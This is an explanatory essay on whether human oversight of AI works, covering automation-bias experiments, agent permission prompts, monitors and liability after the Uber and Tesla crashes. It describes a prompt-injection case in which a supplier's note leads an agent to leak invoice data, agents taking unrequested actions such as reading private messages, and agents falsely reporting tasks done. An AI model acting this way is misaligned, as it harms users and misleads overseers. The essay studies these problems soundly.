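A compensation fund can pay the pedestrian even if nobody could have stopped the robot, but most of the other answers depend on someone having been able to. The EU AI Act, for instance, relies on overseers to notice when a system malfunctions, and advocates of meaningful human control want designs that let a person step in when she has reason to. Psychologists have doubted for decades that people are good at this kind of oversight. Recent experiments with doctors, recruiters and users of AI agents mostly support those doubts, but some overseers did well, and the differences between the experiments suggest why.

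### Why watching a machine is difficult

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), she found that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, monitoring for the unexpected, while their skill at it declines. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, found a legal version of these ironies in five case studies. Lawmakers who simply added a human to the loop or removed one tended to leave the value they wanted to protect more exposed than before.

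One problem is that people watching for a signal miss it more often as it becomes rarer and the watch grows longer, a pattern that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls well documented. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites visual search experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people often missed rare items, as did newly trained airport screeners. Better AI therefore doesn't necessarily make oversight easier, because as its mistakes become fewer, each remaining one becomes harder to catch.

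Overseers can also lose skill because they get less practice at the task itself. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect precancerous growths. The doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

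The effect of time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI support to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates worse.

Any of these can cause automation bias. Its opposite is unwarranted distrust, in which the overseer rejects correct output. An employer who warns staff against one may cause the other.

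### Doctors with faulty advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known medical experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

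Training in AI does not fully protect people from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants chose to use the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

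Both groups had AI advice, so the 14 points measure how much worse doctors did with bad advice than with good advice. They don't show whether doctors would do better without AI. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

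When doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in about 65% of cases. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when none of the AI's sources seemed to support its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources generously. Still, most people would advise an overseer to check the sources, and in these cases checking may have made doctors more confident in a wrong answer.

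Some cases lead doctors and AI to the same wrong diagnosis independently, so a matching error is not necessarily the result of automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave a matching diagnosis in 56.9% of cases. In a comparison group, the AI ran in the background and doctors never saw its suggestions, but their diagnoses still matched its errors in 40.4% of cases. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

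Overseers may follow an AI's output even after noticing that it is wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they classified the image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. Anyone judging their oversight from a log of their image readings would therefore have overrated it.

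The most encouraging result comes from a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that only 12 met a strict definition of harm from adopting its error. One likely reason is that the pathologists were diagnosing the slides themselves, which keeps a person more engaged than approving someone else's diagnosis. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, which fits the pathology result. Many of the other participants were online workers paid to finish quickly, who had little reason to check the AI's answers.

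### Distrust, and overseers with other priorities

Doctors also reject good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They were right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they went on to accept its recommendation, but in only 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. A high override rate is therefore not enough to show that oversight is working, because some overrides are mistakes.

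The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on whether overseers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. A third had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

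Participants followed the two systems equally often. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men and made participants less likely to choose Italians.

Participants often went against the AI's advice, yet its bias still influenced their choices. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion.

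Pay may explain part of this. The researchers rewarded participants for choosing applicants who did well at sums or repaid their loans, not for treating them fairly. The participants had the power to reject a biased recommendation but may have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. In interviews, 13 of them said that in their real jobs they put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. A bank creates the same conflict when it pays loan officers for repayments and also expects them to correct its software's bias.

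### What has helped

Explanations have a poor record of helping people catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

Making corrections easier seems more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. An employer could therefore weaken oversight by asking for written justification for overrides but not for approvals.

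Warnings about particular cases can also work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which were wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light that rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Their oversight improved because three other AI models did part of it. The average of those models' ratings set the traffic light's colour, which showed doctors where to direct their attention but would be green for any error that all the models shared.

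A human overseer may not improve on the system's decisions. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Doctors did better with either approach than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. If that holds in practice, a hospital can't justify requiring a doctor's approval as a way to reduce errors, though it could still want someone who can answer to the patient.

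### A thousand letters a day

Suppose an insurer uses AI to draft letters about what its customers' policies cover. An overseer, Marta, reviews 1,000 letters a day, ten of which contain a mistake. At 30 seconds each, this takes her 8.3 hours without a break. She catches half of the mistakes and wrongly blocks 5% of the correct letters.

Marta blocks five of the ten wrong letters and lets the other five go out. She also blocks about 50 of the 990 correct ones, so only about 9% of her interventions are right. She approves 95% of the correct letters, which is not unusually suspicious, but correct letters outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. Colleagues who see that about ten in every eleven of her blocks were unnecessary will probably press her to block less, and she will then miss more mistakes.

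Without Marta, ten bad letters would go out and no good ones would be delayed. She catches five of the bad letters but delays 50 good ones. Leaving aside her salary, that is worthwhile only if misinforming a customer is at least ten times as bad as delaying a letter. It probably is if the letter is about cancer treatment, but not if it confirms a change of address.

Whether Marta is to blame for the five mistakes she missed depends, as with Jonas, the benefits caseworker, on whether she used the little time she had. If she overlooked a wrong clause in a letter she read in her eighth hour, she did what most people would have done. The insurer could predict that she would miss about five mistakes a day, though not which ones. It is therefore the better target for blame, and it owes the customers an explanation even if Marta was careless.

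Her manager would also struggle to prove from one day's results that she was careless. If the system makes ten mistakes a day, an overseer with a 50% chance of catching each one will catch three or fewer on about one day in six through bad luck alone.

The insurer could instead use ranking software to pick out the 200 riskiest letters for Marta to review. She could then spend two and a half minutes on each in the same 8.3 hours. Suppose those 200 included eight of the ten mistakes, and the extra time let her catch 80% of the mistakes she saw, while she still wrongly blocked 5% of the correct letters. On an average day she would stop 6.4 bad letters and about 9.6 good ones, so 40% of her interventions would now be right. The other two bad letters would never reach her, and whoever decided that she should see only 200 letters would be responsible for them.

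### Agents that act faster than people can review

Now suppose the insurer replaces the drafting software with 20 AI agents that look up policies, change records and make payments. Each takes 600 actions an hour, so together they take 12,000. If each action took 30 seconds to review, the insurer would need 100 people to review them as they happened. It would have to slow the agents down or let most actions through without review.

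Many companies keep their agents on a short lead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Frequent interruptions have their own cost, however. Of the 16 users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, approval was automatic, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not reveal what the command would do. (Some reports involved both.)

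*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. A long record of approvals therefore does not prove that a company's staff judged the agent safe.

Prompts also show one action at a time, and the harm may depend on earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

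They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every participant judged 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
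| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information helped, but it took participants about twice as long and required more effort. The advantage of the last prompt over the full log is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the data are also compatible with no difference. Even with the best prompt, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. Each participant made only 12 decisions, and half of the actions were unsafe. Someone who sees hundreds of prompts a day and one unsafe action a month would probably do worse.

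*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. For the last study, the researchers built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

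Another option is to let a second AI review the first. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that this is often the only alternative to user approval in commercial products, and that users may have little or no control over the reviewer. Automated review can be effective. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitoring software to block suspicious actions automatically, the share of test runs in which one agent did something unsafe fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. None of their prompts achieved as large an improvement, although the tests were different. No human judges the individual actions, so responsibility has to come from the decision to rely on the monitor and from whatever testing preceded that decision.

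### Oversight set in advance

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the human's work to before the agent starts. In their example, an agent handles mail and calendar for the head of a research group. Over a week, it declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason such as a scheduling conflict. But most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The group head cares about supervising students and would object to this pattern, but no single refusal would have alerted her to it.

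They suggest that she write a "normative agenda" for the agent, covering four things:

- what the agent is for, and which purposes come first if they conflict;
- which actions, data and contacts are off limits;
- what it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, such as her duty to students;
- when it must stop and ask her.

Technical barriers then enforce as much of the agenda as possible, for example by denying the agent access to unpublished manuscripts. Afterwards the overseer looks for patterns across many actions and revises the agenda. She might add a rule that the agent must ask before it declines a second student in a week. She still intervenes during the work, but only in situations she has chosen beforehand.

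This resembles Wood's limits set before launch, with the addition of regular inspection and revision. Its main advantage is that people make the important judgements when they have time to think. Some people already work this way. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers anticipated an agent's likely mistakes, configured it to avoid them and revised its plan before it began. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Some evidence also suggests that prevention matters more than vigilance. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer, in which the choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users faced than on how well users corrected them.

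The best direct test so far had disappointing results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

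The people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than those who judged each action separately. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for those who judged each action. Writing a rule may have made them feel protected, but the experiment was not designed to test this. The few "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to notice them.

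Rules set in advance therefore need to determine some of the agent's actions. Yan's participants set four broad rules once and could not learn from a first day's mistakes, so the experiment did not test the inspection and revision that Baum and colleagues consider essential. Some of the unrequested actions were also harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group let the agent do.

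Baum and colleagues accept that a written agenda and scheduled inspections could create an illusion of control. A manager might sign the agenda, skim a monthly report and change nothing. The records may also be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. An inspector should therefore use records that the agent does not write, as Hossain and colleagues' monitor does. If people cannot make an agent follow an agenda, or cannot inspect what it did, Baum and colleagues recommend postponing its use for high-risk work. A company that ignored this advice would struggle to excuse itself later by saying that the agent was impossible to oversee.

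### Measuring whether control is real

An overseer's approvals and questionnaire answers don't show that the overseer had control. Yan's participants reported high control in all three groups, including the group that let through the most unrequested actions. Several other measurements would be more informative.

| Measurement | Result that would count against real control |
|---|---|
| Plant known errors among the outputs | Overseers miss most of them, or miss many more late in a shift |
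| Time how long overseers need to notice a problem and stop the system | The harm usually happens sooner |
| Follow each override to its outcome | Colleagues ignore sound overrides, or managers penalise the people who make them |
| Change a rule that someone set in advance | The agent behaves as it did before |
| Compare results with and without the overseer | The overseer makes no difference |

The timing test would have revealed Amira's problem, and her employer could have run it before sending out any robots. The comparison in the last row needs more care, because an overseer may be able to stop a system that hasn't gone wrong yet.

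Planted errors would test Marta as directly as they would test Jonas, but the insurer should also count the correct letters she blocks, or she could get a perfect score by blocking everything. A hundred planted errors would measure her catch rate to within about ten percentage points. They would also make errors more common than usual, which may make her more alert. The insurer could avoid this by planting errors permanently, which might also improve her work. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recalled that finding a non-existent article among an AI's citations "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things.

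*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also treats the quality of oversight as something to measure, and recommends a second reviewer for consequential actions. Employers would need to budget for this work before they buy a system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results equally reliable, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have seen almost no difference between the systems, and might have hired too few reviewers.

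## Who is blamed and who pays when a supervised system fails

Employers could use tests like these to learn in advance what an overseer can realistically prevent. After an accident, courts, managers and the public often judge the overseer without this evidence. Critics of human control fear that blame will fall on whoever was closest to the machine, while people who had earlier and greater control over it escape blame.

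### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash and absorbing the force. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to automated systems. When such a system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal responsibility for behaviour over which she had little control. Elish argues that this protects the technology at the operator's expense.

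One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, the autopilot disconnected because of a faulty device that the airline was already replacing on other aircraft, and the pilots then made a series of errors and stalled the plane. Elish argues that commentators and the official report heavily blamed the pilots and treated the mechanical fault largely as an afterthought.

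Elish's nuclear case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. The panel had misled them into reducing the emergency cooling water, which was a serious mistake.

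The Air France crew had more control than Amira, the delivery-robot supervisor, because they had about four minutes and an aircraft that could still fly, while Amira had one second. The pilots did make errors, though years of automated flying had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. They died, so no court could try them. Prosecutors in France instead took Air France and Airbus to trial for manslaughter, and a Paris court acquitted both at first instance in 2023.

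People use "moral crumple zone" for three claims that need different evidence:

- Observers blame the nearest human more than she deserves. Experiments can test this.
- Courts and employers do the same. Testing this requires records of what happened to operators and companies after real accidents.
- Designers put a human in the system so that she will take the blame. That is a claim about motives, and the best evidence would be internal documents.

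Elish's definition covers operators who end up in this position "accidentally or intentionally", so it does not depend on the claim about designers. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, describes how law and public opinion kept holding pilots responsible as autopilots took over more of the flying, a pattern that does not require anyone to have planned it. Avery finds the thesis compelling but calls the evidence for it anecdotal, and points out that it reveals little about people with no stake in the outcome, such as jurors.

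### Experiments on blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. If only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Beckers and colleagues (2022) asked whether people allow for the difficulty of taking over suddenly. Their participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most.

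Avery's experiments concern handoffs, in which a machine passes control or a decision to a human. In the main driving study, 30 Americans eligible for jury service read 16 reports of accidents in which a car's AI had told the driver to take over. The reports differed in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how long after the handoff the accident happened. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0, "definitely the human driver", to 100, "definitely the AI". The average rating was 12.5, and every report averaged below 28.

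Avery suspected that people might hesitate to fault software but not the people behind it. He reran the study with "the developers of the AI" at the top of the scale, then with the company that created it, and the averages were 12.4 and 15.4, respectively. Asking about blame, legal liability or proximate cause (the legal term for a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability) instead of fault made no significant difference. Avery calls the tendency *fumble bias*.

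A second study with 130 participants tested whether people simply blame anyone who receives a handoff. In the scenario, a judge set bail for a Black defendant at $40,000, rather than the more usual $5,000, after an expert adviser recommended the higher sum. The defendant could not pay and spent significant time in jail before the charges were dismissed. The adviser was an AI for half of the participants and a human for the other half.

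| Version of the bail case | Average fault (0 = judge, 100 = adviser) |
|---|---|
| Human adviser | 46.8 |
| AI adviser | 37.6 |
| AI adviser, in a follow-up study with 80 new participants | 38.3 |
| The same, with an explanation of how handoffs disadvantage people | 49.4 |

Participants divided the fault about equally when the adviser was human, but shifted it towards the judge when the adviser was an AI. Avery suggests they did so because people see machines as lacking moral capacity. Explaining the problem to participants removed the shift, but the explanation was not neutral. It told them plainly that handoffs set people up for failure, and a defendant's lawyer would object to a judge reading it to a jury.

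These results show whom people blame, but calling the pattern a "bias" also implies that they are wrong. Some of Avery's drivers had been driving for half an hour or more when they crashed, and blaming them seems reasonable. In the bail scenario, participants were told that the judge was ultimately responsible and had to review every case. If a machine cannot be at fault, as most philosophers think, participants who shifted fault from the AI to the judge may have reasoned correctly, given that those were the only two options. The driving results are harder to justify, because participants could have blamed the company but still blamed the driver, even when the crash came moments after the handoff.

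Doctors face a related problem when they disagree with AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 people act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The figures below are the proportions who sided with the patient.

| | No AI | AI missed it too | AI found it |
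|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 65.2% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Jurors did not judge her significantly less harshly when the AI had also missed the problem, but they judged her much more harshly when it had found the problem. When jurors also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, support for the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. The change in the cancer case was small.

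An earlier study of 2,000 people by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found that doctors could reduce their risk of liability by accepting an AI's advice to give standard care. Rejecting its advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection. The two studies suggest that doctors have a legal motive to agree with AI, which could worsen automation bias. Jurors in both studies judged only the doctor, so neither study shows that jurors spare the AI's maker.

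In other experiments, people blamed the machine more. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared an automated car's mistake with a human driver's mistake in the same kind of situation, and participants blamed the automated car more. This is consistent with Avery, because people may hold machines to a higher standard when they judge each separately, but still blame the human when both are in the same car and are rated on a single scale. The results also depend on who made an error, who acted last and what participants knew about human limits. A scale on which more fault for the driver means less for the company cannot record the view that both are fully to blame, which is often the most sensible view.

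### Tempe: the driver's phone and Uber's brakes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

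The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and discarded her earlier positions with each switch, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and the operators had sometimes encountered people doing so.

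With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, to allow for false alarms and give the driver time to take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Later tests suggested that Volvo's system might have avoided Herzberg or at least slowed the car. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and left Volvo's system on.

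SiliconANGLE (2019) reports that the safety driver had been looking at her phone for 34% of the trip and had been streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and started to steer only 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the collision. Chiodo and colleagues stress that the car's warning came too late to help the driver. However, she could have seen the danger without a warning.

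The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the 2018 Uber crash. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to guard against their inattention, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited pedestrian Elaine Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of the company's decisions (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019).

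Visual Expert, a human factors website, finds the NTSB's ranking surprising, because the board accepts that people are bad at monitoring automation and then names a lapse in monitoring as the probable cause. The NTSB called the driver's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The objection is fair, but streaming a show goes beyond the drifting attention that any monitor would struggle to prevent. The NTSB does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages, so "probable cause" should not be read as a verdict.

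Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber paid Herzberg's family in the civil settlement, but only the driver has a criminal conviction.

The Tempe crash is a partial example of a moral crumple zone. The driver was careless, so she deserved some of the blame she received. But Uber had more control over the risk, had it months before the crash, and did not properly use its tools for checking on drivers. The stronger complaint is that no criminal court examined Uber's decisions about the risk.

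### Benavides v. Tesla: a third of the fault

Just over a year later, on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

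The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the pretrial evidence, much of which counted against McGee. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he had overridden the limit by pressing the accelerator. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

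There was also evidence against Tesla. It told drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but let them switch it on elsewhere, including on this road. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the feature.

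McGee knew that the car was not self-driving, but he thought it would stop for a parked car. In terms of the tracing condition, he understood his own role but not what the system could do, much like the driver in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' example who believed the advertisements.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Compensatory damages totaled $129 million (Michigan Public, 2025). Tesla owed a third of that, $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

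McGee's 67% share of the compensatory damages is about $86 million, and Tesla does not have to pay any of it. The victims could collect from McGee only what he had agreed to in the settlement, and few private drivers could pay anything close to $86 million. Without punitive damages, the victims would probably have recovered much less than their losses. The European Union's directive avoids this weakness of proportional liability.

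The outcome also depended on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most American states, a driver found 67% at fault, as McGee was, would recover nothing. If he had been the only victim, Tesla could have owed no damages, even with the same finding against it.

The jury gave the company 33% of the fault, which would score 33 on Avery's scale, compared with an average of 15 in the version that named the company. The jury's figure was higher even though McGee's conduct was worse than that of many of the drivers in Avery's study. The jurors had weeks of evidence about Autopilot's design and Tesla's records, whereas Avery's participants had a short description of each accident. Information about the company may reduce the tendency to put nearly all the fault on the driver, though one case cannot prove this.

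Tesla (2025) asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone was to blame and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It argued that the car was doing what he told it to because his foot was on the accelerator, and that the plaintiffs' experts had conceded he might have been distracted without Autopilot. Tesla also argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages against it, which would cut the total to about $170 million.

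Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court, and the case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to set the verdict aside or apply the cap. A bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems failed in Florida's Senate in March, but its sponsor could introduce it again.

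### What two cases show about courts and designers

The two outcomes differ largely because one case was criminal and the other civil. A prosecutor has to prove a particular defendant guilty beyond reasonable doubt, which is easier against a driver filmed looking at her phone than against a company whose failures involved many people. A civil jury can divide fault and hear about design choices made years earlier. Courts may therefore produce moral crumple zones more often in criminal law than in civil law.

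Benavides may not be typical of civil cases either. It produced the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot accident. Tesla had settled most earlier claims or had them dismissed, and California juries found for the company in two Autopilot trials in 2023.

The claim that designers intend the human to take the blame has less support. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". This probably meant that the law required a driver whom the technology would soon make unnecessary, though it could be read as an admission. Marquette University Law School describes a "blame the driver" strategy in Tesla's litigation, but a company can adopt such a strategy after a crash without having designed the driver's role for that purpose. In Tempe, Uber's design relied on the safety driver to brake, but the NTSB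 attributes this to technical problems such as false alarms and radar interference.

A company can also benefit from the arrangement without planning it. Tesla had a record of 23 strikeouts and let McGee continue. This is evidence that Tesla was indifferent to a known risk, and victims can win a claim without proving a worse motive.

### Whether shielding operators would make them careless

Defenders of operator liability say critics excuse people like McGee too readily. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that a reasonably safe product does not become unsafe because reckless people can misuse it. It adds that the features McGee's car lacked were not customary in 2019 and that some carried risks of their own. Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane, for example, could stop a car for something that wasn't there and cause a rear-end collision.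 The Chamber fears that manufacturers will stop offering safety features if they have to pay whenever a driver misuses one.

Economists use the term moral hazard for a related worry, that people take less care when somebody else bears the cost. Avery cites a game-theory model by Di, Chen and Talley that examines how this could affect drivers of automated cars. A safety driver who knows that only her employer will answer for a crash has less reason to put her phone away.

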